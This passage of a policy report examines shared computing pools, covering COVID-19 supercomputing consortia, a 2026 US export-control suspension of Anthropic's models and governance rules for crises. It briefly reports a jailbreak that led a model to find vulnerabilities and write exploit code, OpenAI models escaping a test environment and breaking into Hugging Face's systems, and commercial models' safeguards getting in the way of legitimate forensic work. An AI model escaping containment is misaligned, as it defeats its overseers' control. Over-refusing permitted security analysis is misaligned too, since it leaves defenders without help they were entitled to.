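Demand fell even more sharply than in the United States. PRACE received 80 applications in the first four months. According to HPCwire's *PRACE Boosts Support to COVID-19 Research* (2020), PRACE had reviewed 83 by December and awarded 30 of them more than 500 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). Successful projects used their time over six months. PRACE's regular calls award 2.5 billion core-hours over a year, so the fast track awarded core-hours at about 40% of the usual rate.

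Speed affected which projects PRACE chose. Seventeen teams wanted to screen chemicals for possible drugs, several with overlapping methods, and PRACE supported six. It avoided backing the same idea twice, which López and colleagues admit could favour whoever applied first over whoever had the most mature plan. The committee also had to reject applicants who mainly wanted free supercomputer time. A pool that decides in days will probably accept more immature plans and more opportunists, which is tolerable when an allocation lasts a few months and the worst outcome is some wasted computing.

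### A million volunteers

Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). It had been running since 2000, so it already had the software to split protein simulations into small jobs for home computers.

Its computing power is harder to state. The project announced 470 petaflops on 20 March 2020, according to Hill's *Folding@home Tops World's Fastest Supercomputer With 2.4 ExaFLOPS For COVID-19 Research*. Five days later the figure was above 1,500, and in April it reached 2,400. But AnandTech's *Folding@home Reaches Exascale* (2020) explains that these totals included every device that had returned any work in the previous 50 days, so someone who ran the program for one evening could still be counted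 weeks later.

Zimmerman and colleagues estimated a peak of 1,010 petaflops, counting only devices that took part within a three-day window and assuming that all of them were old and slow. That is less than half the headline number but still about three times the computing power of the whole American consortium at launch.

Folding@home could not use the donated computing power as fast as it arrived. Volunteers returned about six terabytes of data an hour, and TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020) reports that staff had to stop setting up some new projects in order to clear space on the servers. According to the Inter Press Service, the project also ran out of simulations to hand out. For a while it was short of scientists' time and server space, and many of the donated computers presumably sat idle.

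The surge did not last. Volunteers on the project's forum noticed that its computing power had fallen to 2,190 petaflops. In *Over 2 exaflops!*, uyaem partly attributed the fall to the 50-day count including people who had completed only a job or two. Rosetta@home, a similar project, has lost about 86% of its computing power since September 2020.

### What the computing produced

By the end of 2021, the American projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. A few had a practical use. Researchers at Duke University simulated the airflow in a ventilator shared between patients, and applied to the US drug regulator for emergency authorisation. A team in San Diego published forecasts of each county's hospital and intensive-care beds on a website of California's public health department.

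Most of the computing went into earlier stages of research, where its effect is harder to trace. Jeremy Smith's team at the University of Tennessee used Summit to predict which chemicals might stop the virus. Laboratory tests of its predictions found three approved drugs that inhibited live virus. Brase and colleagues wrote in 2022 that two of the compounds were in clinical trials. Smith told DCD that such predictions are wrong nine times out of ten. They can still be worth making, because testing a molecule in a laboratory costs $10 to $20 and there are millions to choose from.

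Smith was using Summit for this work before the consortium existed, so the consortium probably does not deserve all the credit for it. The same applies to the work of other experienced teams that might have got machine time another way, perhaps a few months later.

Folding@home's volunteers simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein movement, whereas modern datasets often cover only a few millionths of a second for a single protein. The simulations revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins that drugs might target, and the COVID Moonshot, an international effort to develop a patent-free antiviral, used the data. Most of the work of developing a drug comes after finding a pocket.

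Among the organisers, Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed", and López and colleagues say that the effect of PRACE's call is "still difficult to measure". The machines were available within days, but both groups noticed that many of the people whose projects could have helped soonest, on patient care and the spread of infection, could not make good use of them. These people had less experience with supercomputers, or their software was not ready to run on them. Patient data was also hard to get, and the American consortium had weak links with hospitals.

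The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint, says that the shift also delayed other research and added to the workloads of the people involved. None of the researchers who spoke to DCD was paid for their work with the consortium, whose members met three days a week, and many had to keep doing their normal jobs as well.

### Why it was so fast

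The best-supported explanation for the speed of all three pools is that they relied on something that already existed. The consortium used XSEDE's application system, PRACE drew its reviewers from its standing committees, and Folding@home already had its software. Brase and colleagues put this first among their lessons. If the organisers had needed to build a review system in March 2020, the first project probably would not have started that month.

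They also had a goal that no member opposed. Members could disagree about which drug was promising, but none stood to lose if a project succeeded. That is unlikely to be true in a political emergency.

**Donors kept control** of their machines. Companies and laboratories chose what to offer, sat on the committee that matched projects to machines, and admitted users through their own procedures. Folding@home's volunteers could stop whenever they liked. The drawback was that no donor had promised to stay, but such a small commitment probably explains why competitors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to take part within days.

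The members did not need agreements on secrecy or intellectual property because researchers intended to publish their work. To avoid needing such agreements, the American consortium accepted only open, publishable projects, and Brase and colleagues think it lost some useful work by drug companies as a result. The rule would also have excluded a newspaper working with leaked documents.

Government leadership mattered for the American consortium because the Department of Energy owned its largest machines and officials could commit them directly. An invitation from the White House is also hard for a company to ignore. Folding@home, however, grew without government leadership. Leading the consortium also gave officials influence over its membership, since the White House science office vetted organisations that wanted to join. When DCD asked about China's absence, Dabbar cited security concerns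 and the country's approach to science.

### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The consortium's organisers concluded that the country should not have to improvise again. They wanted a permanent staff to handle proposals, legal permission to use government machines, and earlier contact with the health and emergency agencies, all arranged before the next crisis. In December 2020 the White House science office asked for ideas about a standing reserve of computing power. It received seven responses, including one from the consortium's executive committee.

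The resulting blueprint, which the National Science and Technology Council published in October 2021, compares the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian aircraft that assist the American military in a crisis. A programme office would define what triggers the reserve, sign agreements with members in advance and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve the rules for activating the reserve.

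The blueprint has a sensible way to avoid paying for idle machines. Agencies would buy about 20% more capacity than they needed and use it for ordinary research. In return, they would commit a much larger fraction of the whole system during an emergency. An agency that spent $100 million a year on computing would have to spend another $20 million. The office and its shared software would cost much less than the extra machines, an estimated $4 million a year.

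Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a founding member of the consortium, suggested in its response that providers should not be able to opt out once the reserve needed their machines. That would make the reserve more dependable than the consortium, but some of the companies that volunteered in 2020 might not have joined on those terms.

Three years later, the reserve was still a plan. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a one-day discussion in August 2024 in which 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, considered how the reserve might respond to a huge gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Nobody had yet decided how large a crisis should be to activate the reserve, or whether it should support only research or also urgent operations such as planning evacuation routes.

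The participants saw legal authority as the main obstacle. They thought agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but that permission to share resources could take months, even in a crisis, and might need action by Congress or the president. The government helped to create the consortium in a week, but its members were volunteers and supported only open research. A reserve with wider duties needs permissions that the consortium did not, so it will be faster only if agencies obtain them beforehand.

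They do not seem to have got far. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has a pilot office for the reserve, with members from the defence and energy departments, the National Institutes of Health and NSF. In February 2026, the office's page listed two activities, the 2024 exercise and a workshop in March 2025, and its stated purpose was still to "envision a pathway" to rapid access.

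## Who can order a pool to stop or change its work?

US officials have spent more than four years seeking the permissions that a standing computing reserve would need, but permission can be taken away much more quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, and within hours the company switched them off for customers everywhere.

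### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

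The government learned of the Amazon report and acted on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

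The Commerce Department relaxed the ban in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and that this access covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

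The government says that Fable 5 was dangerous and that Anthropic would not withdraw it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the version given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the model down, and when the company refused, they turned to export controls as a last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

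Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was. It said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

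Critics focused on the procedure and on the bad relations between the two sides. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said this kind of letter did not require such a review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, objected to officials making major policy through private letters to single companies. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

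Hegseth had been fighting Anthropic since February, when he and the president declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind those measures "slim". The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

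That ruling makes the critics' suspicions more plausible, but it concerned a different department and a different measure. At least one other company besides Anthropic was also under pressure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that on 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first.

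### The legal basis

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

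The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the worry about those services has some basis in fact, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person.

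It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

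Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares AI models with ordinary software. The rule against releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States covers source code, which programmers can read, but not compiled code, which machines run, even though an expert can laboriously recover source code from compiled code. Someone can similarly train an imitation of a model on enough of its answers, so the essay doubts that this possibility makes every answer an export.

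The government has arguments too. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology. Rozenshtein thinks a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if, for example, it contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool. He considers the legal framework plausible overall but says it fits the weights much better than remote use.

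A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Kessler suggested in July that his bureau might use the method again. He told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share their models with the government before release, although such sharing is officially voluntary.

### Open weights and foreign members

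A pool that runs published weights has better legal protection than Anthropic did. American export rules generally exempt technology that anyone can get without restriction. A control on the weights of very large models, announced in January 2025, also exempted published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The government never enforced that control, and the Commerce Department formally removed it in November 2026. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, concludes that a genuinely published model is in principle outside the rules that Commerce used in June.

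If a pool adapted an open model to search leaked documents and kept the new weights private, the exemption for published technology might not cover them, and it would not cover a closed model that a pool resells. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to stop foreign staff from reaching a restricted model through the companies' own software, even when the software passes requests on automatically. The Inference Cooperative, which buys access to models from outside providers, could have the same problem if one of those models came under export controls.

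Universities might cope with a ban on foreign users better than Anthropic did, because they know who their students and staff are, but they would still have to exclude a large share of their researchers. A network such as AI Horde, which accepts anonymous requests, could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone.

Governments can also pressure the companies that publish or host open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting may be one of them. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of Axios reporting, describes a White House plan to let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for incidents. Officials blocked the plan because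 they feared it would stifle innovation, but some of them have since left.

In July, American officials threatened to blacklist Chinese developers, and Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on new open models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Washington had not blacklisted any of the developers by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If China stopped exports, a pool could keep running the copies it had, but an American rule on hosting could force a pool in the United States to take them down. A court might strike down such a rule, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

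### What co/core could replace

Later in June, Graze presented co/core, its network for running open models on home computers, as a response to the suspension. In its launch post, Graze argues that Fable 5 and the machines that ran it still existed on the evening of 12 June, and that only the permission had disappeared. Graze hopes for a network of idle computers so large that no institution could switch it off. It admits that such a network is a long way off and that its experiment can't solve the security problems.

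A small pool can serve a newsroom but not the general public. Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If co/core had 1,000 Macs that each produced 20 tokens a second, day and night, it could give 100 million people about 17 tokens each a day, or roughly 13 words. The same Macs could give 1,000 people 1.7 million tokens each a day, more than most of them would use.

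Home computers also run only fairly small models, which were no substitute for one of the best models in the world. People who just needed a good model could use Anthropic's older ones or a competitor's, which stayed online. co/core would have been much more useful if every commercial service had stopped at once, though many more people would then have wanted it.

Larger open models on professional hardware can replace more of what a commercial service offers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards interfered because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days,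 without having to send sensitive data to anyone else. A newspaper with leaked documents would value that privacy too.

### Who can stop which pool

Governments are the most obvious threat to a pool's independence, but its funders, owners, donors and maintainers can stop its work as well.

| Who | What they can do | Pools that depend on them most |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Issue court orders, require export licences, seize machines | Every pool, but especially public programmes, where the state may also own the building |
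| Funder | Cut the money, change its purpose, replace the operator | Public programmes and consortia that rely on grants |
| Machine owner | Take back machines, close accounts, schedule maintenance | Campus clusters, consortia whose members keep their own machines, volunteer networks |
| Cloud donor | Let credits expire, enforce its own terms of service | NAIRR and the Public AI Inference Utility |
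| Network or software maintainer | Shut down a central server, block users, change the rules | co/core and AI Horde |

A member-owned cooperative with its own GPUs would avoid most of these dependencies because its members would fund and own it. It would still have to obey the host state and rely on suppliers for electricity and an internet connection.

Maintainers have the least power when a pool can install its own copy of the software. If the company behind Slurm closed, universities could keep using the version they have, at least until they needed a security fix. By contrast, co/core had only one exchange at launch, so whoever ran that exchange could stop the network.

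A project on donated cloud credits at NAIRR needs the continued goodwill of NSF, Congress and the cloud company, any of which can end it without the others' agreement. Adding partners to a pool makes it more robust only if they can replace each other. A pool can keep running after losing one of five donors that each supply a fifth of its machines, all of the same kind, but if one partner supplies the chips, another the building and a third the money, the pool stops when any of them leaves.

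### The NCAR-Wyoming supercomputer

Funders can change who controls a machine without stopping any of the work on it. On 12 February 2026, NSF announced that it would transfer the NCAR-Wyoming supercomputer from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) to another operator, which it did not name. The Trump administration had said it intended to dismantle NCAR. The machine served more than 4,000 researchers at 575 universities, according to YubaNet (2026).

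NSF told NCAR to work with the new operator to avoid interruptions for researchers. Carlos Martinez, a climate scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that NSF had given scientists and the public no chance to comment and had been secretive about the timing and selection process. He also warned that the move could undermine weather and climate prediction. The complaint about process seems fair, since NSF announced the move before it could say who would take over. The effect on forecasting is harder to predict because it depends on the new operator.

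The announcement concerned the operator and promised continued service, so the case isn't evidence that NSF wanted to suppress particular research on the machine. But if a funder wanted to stop a project, the operator's staff would be best placed to object or delay, and the funder can replace them. The 4,000 researchers had no vote on the transfer and owned none of the hardware, so they could do little except complain.

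### What users may work on

Often nobody needs to order a pool to stop or change its work, because its rules already exclude that work. Acceptable-use rules on research machines typically limit an account to the project that reviewers approved. A biologist who used her computing time for protein folding to examine a ministry's contracts would break those rules, however important the contracts were.

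NAIRR's focus areas concern the type of work, and both NAIRR and EuroHPC have requirements about making results public. None of these rules forbids research about a government or a sponsor.

A political scientist could therefore ask NAIRR for computing time to study how ministries award contracts, and could probably get it if the project fitted a focus area. The newspaper's investigation would be much harder to fit in because it is journalism, not research, and must stay confidential until the reporters finish.

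Permissive rules also offer less protection than they appear to, because the operator interprets them. An operator under pressure from a ministry could suspend an account while it considered whether an investigation counted as research. Even if it decided in the newspaper's favour, the reporters might have lost access during the weeks when they needed it. Donors have further power over work on their own clouds, where their terms of service apply as well as the pool's rules. If a researcher used donated credits to study the donor, the donor could decide whether she had broken its terms.

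### Pools in several countries

A pool with machines in five countries does not depend on one government's consent. Suppose each government independently had a 5% chance in any year of ordering its site to stop some of the work. The chance of all five doing so in the same year would be about one in three million, but the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a pool in a single country. Spreading out therefore reduces the risk of total shutdown but increases the risk of partial disruption.

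The governments would not really be independent, because American companies design most of the chips and American export law still applies to the chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses advanced chips to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts doing this after buying the chips, its owner or operator may have to get the licence.

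Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work as one system count together, even if only a network connects them. A pool that supplied Chinese companies with the computing power of 200 H100s from each of five sites could therefore need a licence, although no single site would cross the threshold. Most university consortia would never supply that much computing to such companies, but a global pool with commercial members might.

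The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. This could affect the Public AI Inference Utility, since AI Singapore is one of its donors and new chips for a site in Singapore may now need US government approval. The rule is open for public comment until January 2027 and may change.

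Laws can also conflict. If the United States blacklisted Moonshot, a pool's American members might need a licence to keep using the developer's technology, while European members who relied on its Kimi K3 model might not. The pool would have to either withdraw the model everywhere or give members different services by letting each site follow its own country's law. Documents can raise a similar problem, since a file that a newspaper can lawfully hold in one country may be a state secret in another.

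Some orders to stop a pool would be justified. If somebody used a pool to attack a hospital's computers, most members would want a court to be able to stop the attack quickly. American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act for similar reasons. Under the bill, according to CyberScoop, the federal cybersecurity agency could order frontier AI laboratories to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill targets laboratories, so it might not apply to a pool that runs somebody else's published model.

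## Could a pool decide quickly enough to respond to an abuse of power?

The Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's two models offline within hours. A pool trying to help the people who lost access would have had much more to do. Somebody would have had to notice the problem, and the members would have had to agree on what had happened and how to respond. The staff would then have had to free some machines and deploy a model on them.

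### Two timetables

Suppose fifteen universities share a cluster, and an AI company closes the account of a newspaper investigating a ministry. The newspaper asks the pool for help the next day. In one version of the pool, all fifteen members vote on any unusual use of the machines. In the other, a committee of three can lend out machines in an emergency, and the staff already run an open model for the members.

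| Stage | Pool that votes | Pool with a committee | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 day | 1 day | Assumed |
| Agreeing on what happened | 14 days | 3 days | Assumed |
| Deciding | 14 days | 1 day | Assumed |
| Freeing machines | 7 days | 2 days | Measured in 2020 |
| Putting a model into service | 3 days | 1 day | Assumed |
| Total | 39 days | 8 days | Mostly assumed |

The measured figures come from the COVID-19 pools, where European centres took about a week to arrange machine time and American ones typically admitted a new user in a day or two. No owner objected in those cases, so a disputed one could take longer. The two weeks for deciding allow time to call a meeting and for members to consult their lawyers. As a rough check, CERN's council of member governments took its first measures against Russia 12 days after the invasion of Ukraine, going by the dates in Physics Today's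 *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

Putting a model into service should be fairly quick. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would download in about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the pool would spend most of the three days testing the service and making it safe for confidential documents. CASC points out that sharing a facility also raises the question of who is responsible for a data breach, which members would have to settle beforehand.

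A pool that already ran a model could skip much of this work. NRP's *Hosted LLMs* describes how the National Research Platform gives researchers and educators free access to a changing set of open-weight models. A new user registers, asks the staff to switch on access for a project, and creates a personal key. The newspaper would need an exception, because UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)* says the service is for people at institutions in a shared login system, with limits on each person's use. CASC warns that demand for running models can spike suddenly. If a commercial service failed, the member universities' students would want the pool's model in the same week, and the newspaper might have to compete with them for it.

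On these figures, the committee saves 24 days and the preparation saves seven. The committee is also much cheaper, since it needs no spare machines, which members could free-ride on. A pool with little money should therefore fix its decision rules first. The savings depend on the assumptions. If the universities could vote online after three days' notice, for example, the slower pool would need 28 days instead of 39.

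The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. By then, the voting pool would still have been waiting for its meeting, and the other pool would have been running a model for ten days. Neither pool would be fast enough to respond to a sudden seizure of power. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted to end it in under three hours. A pool could help in a crisis like that only if the legislators were already using its model.

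### Why the pandemic was an easier case

A pool may first have to establish that an abuse of power took place, whereas nobody had to prove in March 2020 that there was a pandemic. In the newspaper's case, the company may say that it closed the account because the reporters broke its terms, and the ministry may deny that it ever asked, and both could be telling the truth. Even in the well-documented case of June 2026, the government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the reported flaw was.

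Members may also want different outcomes if, for example, one university's law school defends press freedom and another university trains the ministry's officials. Delay then helps one side, whereas nobody gained from a slow response to COVID-19. A ministry that wants a story to come out after an election only has to prolong the members' discussions until polling day.

Whoever is accused of abusing power may also fund the pool. If the ministry funds ten of the fifteen universities, at least three of those ten must vote against their funder to reach a majority of eight. A mistake would also do more harm than in 2020, when a badly chosen drug project wasted some machine time. A university that wrongly accuses its government of abusing power could lose grants for years.

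### The cost of agreement

A pool can protect its members from bad decisions by requiring more of them to agree, but decisions then take longer. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two costs that each member of a group has to weigh.

Requiring more members to agree reduces the harm that each member expects from decisions against its interests. Under unanimity this expected harm falls to zero, because a member can block anything that would hurt it. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort as the number required rises, and both increase sharply near unanimity. If all fifteen members must consent, each can hold out for special terms, whereas if eight are enough, the others can seek a different member's consent instead.

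C(k) is the expected harm when k members must agree, and D(k) is the time and effort needed to get them to agree. The best rule sets k to minimize C(k) + D(k). Buchanan and Tullock drew curves without numbers, so the figures in this example are invented.

| Members who must agree, out of 15 | Expected harm, C | Cost of agreement, D | Total in normal times | Total if agreement costs five times as much |
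|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 61 | 65 |
| 3 | 35 | 3 | 38 | 50 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 62 |
| 12 | 4 | 25 | 29 | 129 |
| 15 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

In normal times, a majority of eight is the best of these rules. In an emergency, when the abuse continues while members talk, letting any three members decide is better. If the decision-makers could lend only a few machines for a short time, and this cut the expected harm to a quarter, the best emergency rule would be to let any one member decide. The total cost would then be 20, compared with about 24 for three members.

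Buchanan and Tullock think it is safer to give one named person the power to act for the group than to give it to every member, since fewer people can then make bad decisions for the rest. But they add in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that it would be irrational for members who might disagree with that person to give them control over anything important. They also think groups should use different rules for different decisions, and require something close to unanimity when the group could take away what a member already owns. For a compute pool, this suggests that a few people could lend out a shared reserve, but that nobody should take over a university's own machines without its consent.

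### Bittensor and CERN

The token network Bittensor is an example of how fast a few people can act. On 2 July 2024, at 7:06 p.m. UTC, a thief began to drain users' wallets. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. By 7:41 it had put the network's validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. The foundation could do this within 35 minutes because it had the technical means to cut off the validators and did not have to wait for users to vote. (Rekt's *Bittensor* has the theft lasting three hours, which is hard to square with the foundation's timeline.)

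The foundation was much slower to notice the underlying problem. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) traces the theft to a fake version of Bittensor's software that somebody had uploaded on 22 May, 41 days earlier. An independent investigator suggested a link to a theft on 1 June, in which one person lost tokens worth $11.2 million. If the two were linked, the June theft was a serious warning a month before anyone halted the network.

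The halt also stopped the transactions of everyone uninvolved in the theft. People with the power to stop a thief in 35 minutes can use it to stop a newspaper just as quickly. The foundation only had to switch something off, whereas a pool that wants to help the newspaper has to find machines and keep them running.

CERN took much longer to end its cooperation with Russia. Russia was an observer at CERN and had agreed in 1996 to contribute to the Large Hadron Collider, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion.

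| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 8 March 2022 | CERN's council suspends Russia's observer status |
| 16 June 2022 | The council declares that it intends to end the cooperation agreement when it expires |
| December 2023 | The council makes the final decision |
| 30 November 2024 | Cooperation with Russian institutes ends |

CERN's council acted within two weeks, but the full break took 33 months. Voting explains only part of the delay. These agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Russia's began in December 2019, and the council chose to let it expire. In the meantime, the council refused new collaborations with Russian institutes (CERN Courier, *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus*, 2022).

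Opinions were divided throughout. Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry* reports that some governments had wanted CERN to go further in March 2022. Physics Today found that CERN's researchers had mixed views. Supporters of the break pointed out that Russian scientific institutions had backed the war, while opponents wanted science to remain a channel between the two sides. CERN also kept a separate agreement with a nuclear research institute near Moscow that gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia, but allowed no new joint projects with it.

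The slow exit had some advantages. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay at CERN, and some would have been in danger in Russia because they had signed statements against the government. CERN and its partners also had time to plan for the loss of Russia's contributions, which included 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments and another 50 million in equipment and other help. A compute pool would also have to plan for the loss of machines if its largest member were the one accused of abuse.

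CERN had an easier decision than a compute pool would, because the invasion was public knowledge and Russia, as an observer, was not one of the member states that decide. Still, the council's first step suggests that a large and divided group can act within two weeks if the step is small and easy to reverse.

### Faster rules and how people could misuse them

Members can save time by settling some questions in advance. They could agree, for example, that any court, legislature or established newspaper that loses an AI service at a government's demand gets 16 GPUs for 30 days. Buchanan and Tullock observe that people reduce the effort of everyday choices by adopting a routine, and an agreed rule would do the same for a pool's decisions.

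A ministry could avoid this trigger by never putting its demand in writing, or by asking the company to slow the newspaper's service instead of closing its account. A newspaper could also stage an incident to get free computing or to embarrass the government. Even if everyone were honest, false alarms would be common, because companies close accounts for many ordinary reasons. Suppose 100 eligible organisations lose an AI service in a year, two of them because of an abuse of power. If the trigger activates for both and for 5% of the other 98, about five of its seven activations would be false alarms.

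AWS's donation implied a price of roughly $2.40 per GPU-hour, so each false alarm would cost about $28,000 in machine time. A large consortium could tolerate five of those a year. False alarms would be much worse if the trigger also suspended the accused ministry's access, because the pool would then punish an innocent ministry five times a year. Automatic rules are therefore suitable for lending capacity but not for suspending access.

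An emergency committee exists to judge cases that do not fit a trigger. CASC advises consortia to include decision-makers with authority to act for their institutions. That authority matters as much as the committee's size, because a member who has to ask the university's lawyers for permission saves no time.

Powers that expire limit the damage if the committee is wrong, but they have to last until the full membership can vote. In the timetable above, the committee decides on day 5 and the members cannot vote before day 29. If the committee could lend machines for only 14 days, the newspaper would lose them on day 19 and wait ten days for the vote. A 30-day limit would avoid this gap.

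A committee that wanted to keep its emergency powers could declare one emergency after another, so only the full membership should be able to extend those powers. Two members of a committee of three are also easier to bribe or frighten than eight members out of fifteen. A captured committee might do nothing, which is harder to notice than a bad decision, so the pool could let the newspaper take its request to all the members if the committee has not answered within three days.

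Having all members review a decision afterward makes a committee more careful and lets the losing side object without delaying the response. But if the committee wrongly cut off a hospital, a review a month later would do little to repair the harm. Members could also use a review to punish a correct decision that annoyed their funder, and a committee that expected this would probably avoid difficult cases. A review could also expose the newspaper's sources if members saw its files, so an outside lawyer might have to check the details and report only the conclusions.

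The quickest option is to let each university lend its own machines without asking the others. Manifold did something similar in the Bittensor theft, when it worked with another team to trap some of the stolen funds. Some research facilities also took a stricter position on Russia sooner than CERN did.

Suppose each of the fifteen universities has an independent 20% chance of being willing to help the newspaper. The chance that at least one will help is about 96%, while the chance that at least eight will vote to help is about 0.4%. But if each university also has a 5% chance of falling for a false alarm, the chance that at least one will do so is about 54%, while a majority almost never will. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will act on a mistaken judgment. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse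 in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

For lending machines, this risk seems acceptable because the mistaken university mostly wastes its own capacity. It should act in its own name, however, so that it cannot use the pool's reputation to support one side of a political dispute. Retaliation is the larger problem, because a government can easily punish one university that helps a newspaper but would find it harder to punish fifteen. This is perhaps the best reason to hold a vote even after a member has acted.

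### What the available GPUs could do

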